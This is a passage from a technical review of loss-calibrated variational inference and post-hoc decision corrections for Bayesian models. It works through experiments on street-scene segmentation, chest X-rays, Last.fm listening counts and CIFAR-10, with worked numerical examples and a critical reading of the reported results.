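The reported utilities are also lower than the accuracies imply. Every correct pixel earns 0.8, so the standard network's accuracy of 81.1% should give an average utility of at least 0.649, but its reported utility is 0.619. With the most probable label, the weighted and calibrated networks fall short of their minimums too, at 0.633 against 0.657 and 0.652 against 0.660. Accuracy and utility therefore cannot both be plain averages over the same pixels with the printed utilities. The accuracy may leave out unlabelled pixels, or the utility may be an average over the network's own probabilities, in which case a network could score higher just by being more confident. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains the difference, but the experiment's code is public in Cobb's *LCBNN* repository.

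### Overlap with real cars and pedestrians

A second set of CamVid results compares the chosen labels with the true regions using intersection over union. This is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. A perfect match scores 1. All the scores below use the label with the highest expected utility, so the differences between columns come from training.

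| Class | Standard | Weighted | Loss-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Pedestrians | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Road | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pavement | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Trees | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mean over all classes | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Calibrated training improved the overlap for cars and pedestrians, the classes that the utilities favour, without visibly reducing it for roads, pavements or trees. This result is the 2018 paper's strongest evidence for the method. The improvement barely changes the average utility, partly because pedestrians fill few pixels.

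The scores for pedestrians are still very low. A score of 0.13 means that the network gets about seven pixels wrong for every pedestrian pixel it labels correctly, compared with about 16 for the standard network. The utilities are part of the cause. They make "pedestrian" and "cyclist" equally good labels for every pixel, so the choice between the two is arbitrary, but a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian counts as an error in the overlap score.

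Intersection over union also does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm, although the utility function was meant to avoid missed pedestrians. The accuracies suggest that fewer false alarms explain at least some of the gain. Switching to the cautious decision rule lowered the standard network's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points but the calibrated network's by only 0.7. A more confident network has fewer uncertain pixels for the rule to relabel as cars or pedestrians. Separate counts of missed and falsely labelled pixels would show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, but neither the paper nor the thesis gives them.

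Cobb and colleagues also show maps of expected utility for a few test images, in which cars and pedestrians have sharper outlines after calibrated training. In the thesis, Cobb adds maps of predictive entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread across the possible predictions. In the test image shown, the calibrated network was less uncertain about a pedestrian, and most of its uncertainty was at the edges. Such maps are weak evidence, because the penalty directly rewards high expected utility under the network's own probabilities.

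### Comparisons that would identify the cause

Every network in the 2018 experiments used Monte Carlo dropout. The experiments included no ensemble or sampling method, so they did not measure how much a better approximation would have improved results with the same utilities. In the 2011 experiment, a better approximation had performed far better than loss calibration. Vadera and colleagues later ran both the 2018 method and a sampling method on CamVid.

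A useful control would be to run calibrated training with a neutral utility, 1 for any correct label and 0 for any wrong one, and then make decisions with the real utilities. With the neutral utility, the penalty amounts to self-training. If this control did as well as the full method on corrupted MNIST labels, the benefit would not come from using information about which mistakes matter during training.

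The experiments also lack a baseline whose likelihood allows for wrong labels. Since Cobb and colleagues treat the training loss as a model of label noise, the natural way to handle 50% corruption is to include it in the likelihood. In the MNIST example, this amounts to subtracting 0.05 from each probability and dividing the result by 0.5, which turns 0.30 back into 0.5 and restores the right label.

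The class-weighted baseline could have been stronger as well. *Misaligned by Design* analyses a loss that uses the whole table of utilities. For each training example, it sums the losses for all possible labels, weighting each by the utility of choosing that label given the recorded one. The best output for a label is its expected utility divided by the sum of the expected utilities of all labels. For the second diabetes patient, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the outputs would be 0.299 for "healthy", 0.346 for "mild" and 0.356 for "severe". The Bayes decision is the label with the largest output, here "severe". This loss can represent all nine utilities, and its targets come from recorded diagnoses, whereas the 2018 penalty relies on the network's own choices.

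### Chest X-rays and a related penalty

In *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ghoshal and Tucker (2022) applied the 2018 objective to 5,941 chest X-rays in four classes: normal, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and Covid-19. They fine-tuned a pre-trained image network and replaced dropout with "dropweights", which switches off individual connections instead of whole units. They again compared three kinds of training.

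| Training | Accuracy (%) | Expected loss | Expected calibration error | Uncertainty calibration error | Maximum uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.12 | 0.20 | 13.27 | 16.05 | 3.77 |
| Weighted | 74.09 | 0.16 | 4.71 | 28.79 | 5.42 |
| Loss-calibrated | 80.88 | 0.12 | 7.01 | 10.86 | 1.91 |

Ghoshal and Tucker report an accuracy gain of almost 11 percentage points over the standard network, far larger than any in the 2018 experiments. Their utilities hardly explain it. Correct labels have a utility of 2.1 and wrong ones 1.2 or 1.4. After rescaling so that a correct label is worth 1 more than a wrong one, this is equivalent to an offset of 1.33 or 2. In Cobb's MNIST test, the method's advantage had faded by the time the offset reached 1. Ghoshal and Tucker report no error bars or repeated runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance or details of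 training.

The experiment is also a poor test of cases where some errors are worse than others. Calling a Covid patient healthy and calling a healthy person infected have the same utility, 1.2. Only 68 of the images show Covid, so the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain about 14 of them, and one can learn almost nothing from overall accuracy about how many the network missed.

The results on calibration in the frequency sense are mixed. The weighted network had the smallest expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The calibrated network did best on the two measures that Ghoshal and Tucker propose, which compare error rates with estimated uncertainty. The first is defined as a weighted average of the gaps between these two quantities over groups of predictions, and the second as the largest gap. The largest gap cannot be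 smaller than the average, but the reported value is smaller for all three networks, so at least one measure does not follow its stated definition.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) also adds a penalty to the variational objective of a Bayesian neural network, but its purpose is to correct errors from a wrong model or a crude approximation. The penalty discourages probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. The method takes no utility function, so changing the loss assigned to a missed pedestrian would change the decisions but not the training.

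## Continuous decisions and the choice of utility scale, 2019

The 2011 and 2018 methods choose each decision from a short list, such as three diagnoses or 12 pixel labels. But many decisions are amounts, such as how much stock to order or how large an effect to report for a treatment. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended loss calibration to such decisions in 2019. They also worked out how the utility offset controls the strength of calibration. This offset had weakened the method in Cobb's test on handwritten digits.

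### Sampling parameters and outcomes

For a single data point with decision h, the utility term in the objective is

U(q, h) = E_q[log ∫ u(h, y) p(y | x, θ) dy]

where θ stands for all the unknown parameters. In classification, the inner integral is a sum over a few labels. When y is continuous, the integral usually has no closed form, and training needs its gradient as well as its value. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate it by sampling twice:

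1. Draw standard noise ε and set each parameter to μ + σε, as in Bayes by Backprop.
2. For each draw of θ, draw more noise δ and turn it into possible outcomes. If the model predicts a mean m(θ) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, an outcome is y = m(θ) + sδ.
3. Average u(h, y) over the outcomes for each θ, take the logarithm, and average the logarithms over the draws of θ.

Only ε and δ are random, so the result is a differentiable function of μ, σ and h, and backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to all three. Implicit reparameterisation, a technique from 2018, makes step 2 possible for most common distributions. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues suggest sampling about 300 outcomes in total for each data point.

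The estimate is slightly too low on average because it is the logarithm of a noisy average. If the utility's standard deviation across outcomes is half its mean, the error with ten outcomes per draw of θ is about −0.0125. The error grows when most outcomes have a utility near zero and a few do not. Taking the logarithm of each outcome's utility before averaging would remove the bias, but Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found this numerically unstable for utilities close to zero.

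### Optimising the decisions and the approximation together

For some losses, the best decision is a known summary of the predictive distribution. The tilted loss used in the experiments is one example. For decision h and outcome y, the loss at level τ is τ|h − y| if h is too low and (1 − τ)|h − y| if h is too high. At a level of 0.2, an overestimate incurs four times the loss of an equally large underestimate, and the best decision is the 20th percentile.

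For other losses, finding the best h requires a numerical search. Alternating between q and the decisions, as loss-EM does, then requires a full search for every data point in each round. In the music experiment described below, this was too slow with 100 samples and inaccurate with 10. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues therefore treat each decision as one more parameter, and each gradient step changes q and the decisions together. This requires storing a decision for every training point, which in the music model means about 50,000 decisions in addition to the 44,000 numbers that describe q. When a known summary gives the best decision, alternating works about as well as joint optimisation and takes about as long.

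*From Approximations to Decisions* (Sakaya, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's three developers, describes another option that the published paper left out, in which a small neural network learns to predict the best decisions, replacing a numerical search for each one. On a polynomial regression with a million data points, the network took 4.7 seconds and the search took 39.3, but the network's error was about three times as large. With a thousand points, the search was faster, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 4.4 for the network.

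### How the offset sets the strength of calibration

Take a utility u whose lowest possible value is zero, and replace it with αu + β, where α is positive. The gain of every decision changes from G to αG + β, so the Bayes decision stays the same. With ũ(θ, h) again standing for the utility averaged over outcomes, and β above zero, the utility term becomes

E_q[log(αũ(θ, h) + β)] = log β + E_q[log(1 + (α/β) ũ(θ, h))]

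The first term on the right, log β, depends on neither q nor h, so it does not affect training. The second depends on α and β only through their ratio. When β is large, the second term is approximately (α/β) E_q[ũ(θ, h)], which shrinks towards zero as β grows, leaving ordinary variational inference. When β is zero, α contributes only the constant log α, so it has no effect on training.

Suppose two parameter settings are equally probable under the posterior, and the chosen decision has an expected utility of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The table shows how an offset changes the utility-weighted posterior when α is 1.

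| Offset β | Utility under the first setting | Utility under the second setting | Weighted probability of the first setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 10 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 100.8 | 100.2 | 50.1% |

The units also matter unless the offset is zero. If these utilities are in pounds and the offset is 1, the first setting has a weighted probability of 60%. In pence, the utilities are 80 and 20, and the same offset gives 79%.

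Kuśmierczyk and colleagues recommend shifting utilities so that the lowest is zero, which they call optimal calibration. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2019 conference wrote that, even after several readings, the basis for this conclusion was unclear. The formula shows that calibration is strongest at an offset of zero, but does not establish that this leads to the best decisions. In the two-state power plant example, an offset of zero kept the wrong decision in place, and a larger M corrected it.

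### Losses that have no maximum

The 2011 conversion of a loss ℓ into a utility, u = M − ℓ, requires an M at least as large as any possible loss. Setting M to the largest loss makes the lowest utility zero. But squared error has no largest value, because a prediction can be wrong by any amount. Even when a largest loss exists, a single outlier may make it far larger than the other losses. If two parameter settings give expected losses of 1 and 3, their utilities are 3 and 1 with M = 4. With M = 10,000, the utilities are 9,999 and 9,997, and their relative difference is so small that calibration has almost no effect.

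One remedy uses the linear approximation from 2011, log(M − ℓ) ≈ log M − ℓ/M. The right-hand side is defined even when the loss exceeds M, so M no longer has to be an upper limit. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues first run standard variational inference until it converges, compute the loss for each training point, and set M to a high percentile of these losses, written M_q. Training then maximises

ELBO(q) − (1/M_q) Σ E[ℓ(hᵢ, y)], summed over the training points i

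where the expectation is over both θ and y. This objective is simple to estimate without bias, although, as in 2011, it need not be a lower bound on the log gain.

The other remedy is a transformation that is always positive:

u(h, y) = exp(−γ ℓ(h, y))

A perfect decision has a utility of 1, and very large losses have utilities close to zero. To choose γ, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues replace the exponential, exp(−γℓ), with its tangent at a loss of zero, 1 − γℓ, and require this line to reach zero at M_q, which gives γ = 1/M_q. Under the exponential, a loss of M_q then has a utility of 0.37, and a loss of 2M_q has a utility of 0.14.

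Because the transformation is not linear, it can change which decision is best. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues say in a poster that the transformation "approximately" retains the decisions. The approximation can be poor when the outcomes fall into separate groups. Suppose y is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. For squared error, the best decision is the mean, 4, with an expected loss of 24. The possible losses there are 16 and 36, so the 90th percentile is 36. With γ = 1/36, the decision with the highest expected utility is about 0.5, and its expected squared error is about 36. The experiments score test decisions with the original loss, so this distortion affects only training.

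The same NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the exponential form is equivalent to adding the decision loss to the negative log-likelihood. This is exact when the loss depends directly on θ, since the utility-weighted posterior is then p(θ | D) exp(−γℓ(θ, h)). When the loss depends on outcomes, the equivalence is only approximate, because the exponential is averaged over y before the logarithm is taken. In this reading, γ corresponds to the learning rate in loss-based updating. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that probability theory does not fix that rate and that the user must choose it as part of the decision problem.

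*Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019) avoids the conversion by weighting the posterior by a positive loss. For each decision, the method finds the q that maximises a lower bound on the log risk, then chooses the decision with the smallest bound. In the paper's example, a newsvendor decides how many papers to stock. Unlike the per-example utility terms used since 2018, the loss enters only once, like a change to the prior, so its influence fades as data accumulate.

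### Results on eight schools and Last.fm

The eight-schools model is a standard small test for approximate inference. It uses one noisy estimate of a treatment effect from each of eight schools and assumes the true effects come from a Gaussian with unknown mean and spread. If the spread is small, the effects must lie close together, and a mean-field approximation cannot represent this dependence.

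Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used the tilted loss at level 0.2, which penalises overestimating an effect, and the linearised objective with M at the 90th percentile. Calibration lowered the average loss by about 1%, which they describe as stable but small. With only eight data points, they measured the loss on the training data. The calibrated approximation moved towards a region where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found more posterior probability, and became slightly narrower.

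The second test used counts of how often 1,000 users of the music service Last.fm had listened to each of 100 popular artists. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues took the logarithm of one plus each count, trained on half of the entries and tested on the rest. Their matrix factorisation model has 20 hidden numbers for each user and each artist, and predicts an entry by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the artist's corresponding number and adding up the products. They used the exponential transformation, again with the 90th percentile, for squared loss and tilted loss at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Calibration lowered the average test loss by 1% to 4%.

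The noise level in the music experiment is unclear. The paper gives a standard deviation of 10, which would keep every predictive density below 0.04. But it plots the predictive densities for one user and artist on a scale that reaches 0.3, so the 10 may refer to something else.

A small fall in average loss can still remove much of the regret, because part of the loss is unavoidable. If average loss were 1.00 under the exact posterior and 1.02 under the standard approximation, a 1% fall would remove about half of the regret. There may also be less regret to remove than in classification, where regret jumps as soon as the label changes. Plummer shows that for squared loss, and for tilted loss when the predictive density is continuous and positive at the best decision, regret near that decision grows with the square of the error. Halving a small error therefore removes about three-quarters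 of its regret.

Neither test used a neural network. The eight-schools model has ten unknowns and the music model has 22,000, and both have simpler posteriors than a deep network. The sampling scheme would work for a regression network with weights θ, but these experiments do not show whether calibration helps when an approximation misses whole groups of networks or underestimates uncertainty between clusters of data.

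### Why calibration can help with a symmetric loss

Calibration lowered the average loss on Last.fm even for squared loss and for tilted loss at level 0.5, which treat overestimates and underestimates alike. With squared loss, the best decision is the predictive mean. In the linearised objective, the penalty for one data point is then

(1/M) E[(h − y)²] = (1/M) [Var_q(m(θ)) + s²]

where m(θ) is the model's prediction for given parameters and s² is its noise variance. If the noise variance is fixed, training can reduce the penalty only by reducing the variance of the predictions under q. The observed outcome does not appear. Calibrating for squared loss therefore makes the model more certain of its own predictions, much as the 2018 penalty made classifiers more confident in the labels they had chosen.

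In linear regression with a mean-field Gaussian approximation and known noise, loss calibration has no effect on decisions. The ELBO separates into one part that depends on the means of the weights and another that depends on their variances. The calibration penalty narrows the variances but does not change the means, so the predictive mean stays the same.

Matrix factorisation behaves differently because it multiplies unknowns. If a and b are independent, the variance of their product is

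Var(ab) = E[a]² Var(b) + E[b]² Var(a) + Var(a) Var(b)

Training can therefore also lower the penalty by moving the means towards zero. This regularises the model and can improve predictions on new data by reducing overfitting. It might explain some of the 1% to 4% improvement, although the experiment used the exponential transformation, for which the algebra is more complicated. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues kept the prior's settings fixed. A comparison with standard variational inference after tuning the prior or the temperature would show how much of the improvement requires the decision loss.

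### A constant that should not matter

Two hospitals with the same preferences among treatments could write utilities that differ only by a constant, train on the same data, and still get different approximations and choose different treatments. Sakaya writes that this "betrays the Bayesian decision framework" and lists it among the method's drawbacks.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues recommend basing M on percentiles of the observed losses. On the Last.fm data, both the linearised and the exponential versions gave good results with M anywhere between the 50th and 95th percentiles. The 70th percentile worked best, and Sakaya reports that it gave reliable calibration in most practical experiments. The benefit disappeared at very large values of M, as the formula predicts.

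If prediction errors are Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the squared error is about 8.4 times the 50th, so the weight 1/M can vary by that factor within this range without much harm. The main experiments used the 90th percentile with no tuning, which also supports the claim that the default is workable. However, the evidence for the range comes from a single dataset and model. The best value was in the middle of the range, so stronger calibration is not always better.

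Percentiles also remove the dependence on units, because converting pounds to pence multiplies both the losses and M_q by 100. However, the objective still depends on any constant added to every loss. If M_q is 4, adding a fixed fee of 9 to every loss raises M_q to 13 and reduces the weight on the loss in the linearised objective from 1/4 to 1/13, even though the fee is the same for every decision. Users therefore need a further convention, for example that a perfect decision has a loss of zero.

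When a user can state a utility directly, converting it to a loss and linearising can make results worse. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the utility exp(−(h − y)²) both directly and as the loss 1 − u with the linearised objective. Using the utility directly gave clearly better results for every value of M they tried, because the logarithm is far from linear when utilities are near zero.

Other methods that combine a statistical objective with a decision loss also have to choose a weight. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, train neural networks for tasks such as committing a wind farm to a level of output. Their objective is

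(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss

where the energy score measures how well sampled forecasts match the observed outcome, and the decision loss is the cost of the action that the forecast recommends. They scale both terms to a similar size before training, so that w has the same meaning whether costs are in pounds or pence.

Their weight has a less serious effect in principle. Both terms compare the forecast with the observed outcome, and the true distribution minimises each of them on average. For any w below 1, it alone minimises the sum, so the weight matters only because data and network capacity are limited. At w = 1, the learned distribution degenerated in their synthetic test, although the recommended actions remained good. The loss-calibrated objective does not guarantee that the true distribution is the minimiser. In the example of the patients with identical test results,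 the utility penalty moved the probabilities away from the true frequencies even with unlimited data, and the offset affects how far they move.

### The cost of calibration

On the Last.fm data, calibrated training took about ten times as long as standard variational inference. Much of the extra work comes from sampling outcomes and computing their utilities at every step. Choosing M by percentile also requires a complete standard run first. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues call the extra time manageable and note that calibration can be combined with richer variational families. They did not test whether using the same computation for a richer family would have improved the music predictions more.

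At the Last.fm ratio, a user with five loss functions would need about 50 times the computation of standard inference, because each new loss requires a new fit. Sakaya acknowledges that the improvement is not always large enough to justify the extra computation, and that users may not know their loss in advance or may change it later. The same group therefore also developed a method that leaves the approximation unchanged and corrects the decisions afterwards.

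## Correcting predictions after inference, 2015 to 2026

Vadera and colleagues objected that, under loss calibration, changing the utility changes the beliefs and requires new training. They also pointed out that every inference algorithm needs its own loss-calibrated version, and some algorithms may have no obvious one. Several methods avoid these problems by leaving the posterior or its approximation unchanged. They change how samples represent it, or adjust the resulting predictions and decisions.

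### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

McAlinn and Takanashi make the objection about beliefs more precise by distinguishing decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing, from belief posteriors, which follow from a joint probability model of the parameters and the data. Someone with a belief posterior who plans, before seeing the data, what to do in each case will still prefer that plan afterwards. Beliefs are incoherent if they change with the loss assigned to a mistake, but a decision posterior should change with the losses because they are part of the criterion for choosing it.

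Users can therefore defend a loss-calibrated q as a decision posterior, but this limits what they can use it for. In the earlier example of patients with identical test results, the network that gave the right diagnosis overstated the probability of severe illness by 13 percentage points. A doctor could follow its choice, but should not quote that probability to the patient or pass the network on to a hospital with a different loss function.

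Loss-based posteriors also make models harder to compare. Adding a constant c to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies its normalising constant by e^(−ηc), where η is the weight on the loss. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that the normalising constant, unlike the evidence in ordinary Bayesian inference, gives no definite indication of which model is better. They recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data.

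They also explain why a decision posterior has any spread at all. Someone who judges distributions over actions purely by expected utility should put all the probability on the best action. A wider distribution is optimal only if the criterion contains something else, such as a penalty for moving away from a baseline distribution π. With a penalty of KL(q || π)/η, the best choice is

q(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η L(θ))

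where L(θ) is the loss. The correction that Vadera and colleagues proposed has a solution of the same form.

### Drawing samples where the decisions differ

*Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection* (Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner, 2015) keeps the exact posterior as the target and changes only the distribution the samples are drawn from. The method is a form of importance sampling that draws θ from a proposal distribution s(θ) and multiplies the utility of each draw by p(θ | D)/s(θ), so the average still estimates the expected utility under the posterior. Many proposals give the right answer with unlimited samples, but with some, the best decision can be found with far fewer samples.

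To find a good proposal, Abbasnejad and colleagues first relate regret to the probability of picking a wrong decision. The average regret is at least that probability times the gap between the best and second-best decisions, and at most that probability times the gap between the best and the worst. They then bound the probability by an expression that depends on the proposal only through the variances of the estimated differences in utility. The proposal that minimises the sum of these variances is

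s(θ) ∝ p(θ | D) √( Σ (u(θ, a) − u(θ, b))² ), summed over all pairs of decisions a and b

It favours parameter values that are probable and for which the choice of decision matters.

For the earlier patient with a split posterior, networks with 90% of the posterior probability give a 0.03 chance of disease, and the other 10% give 0.53. Under the doctor's losses, the first group's expected loss is 2 lower without treatment, and the second group's is 48 lower with treatment. The proposal weights each group by its posterior probability times this difference, which gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the first group and 0.1 × 48 = 4.8 for the second, so 73% of the draws come from the smaller group.

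With 11 draws from the posterior, there is a 31% chance that none comes from the smaller group, in which case the doctor wrongly withholds treatment. With 11 draws from the proposal, the chance of a wrong decision is 5%. After reweighting, every draw shifts the estimated difference up or down by the same amount, so the decision follows the direction of the majority of draws.

Abbasnejad and colleagues tested the proposal on three versions of the power plant with a single unknown temperature. It matched ordinary sampling's rate of correct decisions with far fewer samples. With 100 temperatures and 200 samples, the proposal sometimes found the best decision, while ordinary sampling never did. They also simulated a robot that could be at either end of a room. Reaching a charger has a utility of 400, falling down the stairs 1, and any other result 10. The proposal identified the best move after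 a few samples.

The method reduces the error from having few samples. It cannot correct a variational approximation used in place of the posterior, because if q omits the smaller group of networks, the proposal omits it too. Sampling from the proposal also requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, which for a large network is about as hard as sampling from the posterior. A new utility requires new samples, and a new patient may too, because the parameter values that matter differ between inputs. Morais and Pillow group the method with target-aware Bayesian inference, which also uses importance sampling to estimate an expected utility.

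### A network that learns the decision

Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, leave the approximation unchanged and replace the rule that turns predictions into decisions. For example, the usual rule for a tilted loss at level 0.2 is to report the 20th percentile, which is too high if the approximation is too narrow. They replace this rule with a small neural network that takes 20 evenly spaced percentiles of the approximate predictive distribution and outputs a decision.

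The network learns from observed outcomes. It minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(yₙ, hₙ) + (λ/2) Σ (hₙ − h_q,n)²

where hₙ is its decision for data point n and h_q,n is the decision that the approximation recommends. A large λ makes the network copy the recommended decisions, and a small one lets it depart from them. In a second version, the penalty varies between data points. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues refit the approximation to five resampled datasets and allow larger departures where the recommended decision varied more.

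On the Last.fm data, the network lowered the average test loss by 7% to 24% for the tilted losses, while loss-calibrated training lowered it by 1% to 4% across all the losses. The network did not help with squared loss, where loss-calibrated training achieved a small gain. For that loss, the network overfitted without the penalty and only returned to the recommended decisions with a stronger one.

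Because the network is trained on real outcomes, it can correct errors in both the model and the approximation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues demonstrate this with a straight-line model of strongly curved data. Without the penalty, the network inferred each input from its percentiles and followed the curve instead of the model's straight line. This is an advantage for someone who only wants good decisions but a fault for someone who relies on the model's interpretation, and a strong enough penalty prevents it.

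The Last.fm experiment does not separate the two kinds of correction, because it has no reference run with an accurate posterior. It is evidence against the simple explanation that the predictive distributions were all too wide or too narrow by a similar amount. Changing the percentile would largely correct such an error, but a version of the method that changed only the percentile brought no improvement.

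A test on household radon levels in Minnesota is more informative because it used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues stopped variational inference early to obtain approximations of varying quality. After 1,000 iterations, when the approximation was still poor, the correction lowered the test loss for every value of λ they tried. By about 10,000 iterations, the approximation alone did as well as the reference. The penalised correction also matched the reference, but the unpenalised one remained worse because it overfitted.

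In a sparse regression on corn measurements, variational inference failed to converge in three of ten runs. The failed approximations led to very bad decisions, which the correction brought close to the best achievable. A user who noticed such a failure could restart inference instead, but the correction worked without anyone diagnosing the problem.

### A bound on the predictive distribution

Vadera and colleagues applied the idea of a later correction to large classification networks. They had no use for outcomes: their method needs only unlabelled inputs, which they call calibration data, and some approximate predictive distribution p̂(y | x) for each of them. A second network produces a corrected distribution r(y | x). For one input and one decision h, Jensen's inequality gives a bound like the one from 2011, but over outcomes instead of weights:

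log Σ u(h, y) p̂(y | x) ≥ E_r[log u(h, y)] − KL(r || p̂), with the sum over outcomes y

The first term on the right favors a corrected distribution r under which h has high utility, and the second keeps r close to the original predictions. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from r to the predictive distribution weighted by the utility of h. Predictive distributions over ten classes are far easier to handle than a posterior over millions of weights, and the method works the same way however p̂ was obtained.

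In the experiments, Vadera and colleagues start from costs and use the linear approximation with the ceiling M introduced earlier. Training then maximises

−E_r[ℓ(h, y)]/M − KL(r || p̂), added up over the calibration inputs

Computing p̂ for every input means averaging the predictions of many sampled networks. To avoid storing them all, Vadera and colleagues use a distillation method from 2015, in which a single "student" network learns to reproduce the average prediction while the sampler is still running. The whole procedure is as follows:

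1. Sample networks from the approximate posterior and train the student on their predictions for the calibration inputs.
2. For a batch of these inputs, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost under the current r.
3. Hold the decisions fixed and take a gradient step on the objective, with the student's output in place of p̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. At test time, run an input through the corrected network once and choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

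### The decision when every input is free

Suppose r can be any distribution at each input, with no limit from the shape of a neural network. For a fixed decision h, the exact bound is highest when

r(y | x) = p̂(y | x) u(h, y) / G(h), where G(h) = Σ u(h, y) p̂(y | x)

The gap is then zero, so the bound equals log G(h). Maximising the bound over h as well selects the decision with the highest expected utility under p̂, the same one the user would have chosen without any correction. This holds however bad p̂ is, because the objective contains no observed outcomes or information about the exact posterior that could reveal errors in p̂.

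The correction makes the prediction worse for the patient whose exact probability of disease is 0.08 but whose approximate probability is 0.03. The uncorrected decision is not to treat. With M = 95, not treating has zero utility if the patient is ill, so the correction lowers the predicted probability of disease from 0.03 to 0.

After linearising, the best r for a fixed decision is proportional to p̂(y | x) exp(−ℓ(h, y)/M), which is McAlinn and Takanashi's formula with p̂ as the baseline and η = 1/M. For the same patient, the corrected probability is 0.011 instead of 0. But the joint optimum can now differ from the uncorrected decision. With the doctor's costs and M = 95, the joint optimum is to treat only above a probability of 0.075, although the right threshold is 0.05. The exponential gives too little weight to large losses, so the linearised objective allows a higher risk of a missed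 case.

The algorithm may not reach the joint optimum, because it chooses each decision by expected cost under r. If it starts from "no treatment", the corrected probability stays below 0.05 for any patient whose uncorrected probability is at most 0.125. If it starts from "treatment", the corrected probability stays above 0.05 for any patient whose uncorrected probability is at least 0.048. For uncorrected probabilities between 0.048 and 0.125, the algorithm therefore keeps whichever decision it started from, as in loss-EM.

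A correction that starts from p̂ therefore leaves this doctor's decisions unchanged. The same is true for the cost functions in Vadera and colleagues' experiments if r can be adjusted freely at every input, because shifting r in favour of the chosen decision never makes another decision look better. With other utilities, choosing the decision from r can replace the right decision with a wrong one. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and decision A has utilities of 2 and 1 while decision B has 2.9 and 0. A is better, with an expected utility of 1.5 against 1.45. The exact correction for A raises the probability of the first outcome to two-thirds, which makes B look better, at 1.93 against 1.67.

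### Simulated data with a rare class

The simplest of Vadera and colleagues' experiments has two classes in two dimensions, with 90 negative and 10 positive training examples. The loss is 1 for missing a positive and 0.1 for a false alarm. The calibration data are 500 unlabelled points spread evenly over the plane. They corrected three approximations: variational inference, stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), and a Laplace approximation that includes some correlations between weights. The table gives the average decision loss on the test data over ten datasets, with standard deviations.

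| Inference method | Cost without correction | Cost with correction | Average paired difference | Reported spread of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.019 ± 0.011 | 0.016 ± 0.010 | 0.00146 | 0.001 |
| SGHMC | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.017 ± 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Laplace | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Each test set has 100 points, so one missed positive adds 0.01 to the average cost and one false alarm adds 0.001. The largest improvement, 0.003, is equivalent to avoiding three false alarms in a test set. Vadera and colleagues call the improvements marginal and suggest that the approximations were already good.

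The large standard deviations partly reflect variation between datasets, which the paired differences remove. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten datasets, the difference for variational inference is far from zero relative to its standard error. The differences for SGHMC and Laplace are about 0.5 and 1.3 times their standard errors, so chance could explain both. The figures for variational inference are also inconsistent, because costs that round to 0.019 and 0.016 differ by at least 0.002, more than the reported average difference of 0.00146.

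### Referring difficult images to a person

The second experiment lets the network refer an image to a human expert. A correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and a referral has a fixed loss between the two. The best rule is to refer an image when the probability of its most likely label is below 1 minus the referral loss. With a referral loss of 0.3, the network labels an image itself only if that probability is at least 0.7. People with different budgets would choose different referral losses, so the task suits a method that leaves the posterior unchanged.

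Vadera and colleagues rotated each CIFAR-10 image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They used SGHMC to draw 30 samples from the posterior of an 18-layer network. For comparison, they built a loss-calibrated version of SGHMC, which they regard as a strong baseline. It samples from the utility-weighted posterior without a restrictive variational family.

The corrected network had a lower average cost than both samplers at every referral cost. It was also more accurate on the images it did not refer, although this measure depends on how many images each method refers. Replacing the sampled predictions with the student's output did not worsen the results. Training the correction was much faster than running the loss-calibrated sampler, and the speed advantage grew with the number of cost functions.

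### Corrupted labels and street scenes

The third experiment repeats the idea of the 2018 test on corrupted digits. Vadera and colleagues replaced 30% to 70% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Wrongly choosing one of two favoured classes incurred a loss of 0.7, and any other mistake a loss of 1. At low levels of corruption, the correction did about as well as loss-calibrated sampling and slightly better than the uncorrected predictions. At moderate levels it had the lowest loss, and at the highest levels every method did badly. A class-weighted baseline gave the favoured classes a weight of 1.4, although Cobb had selected 0.7 by tuning on a similar MNIST task.

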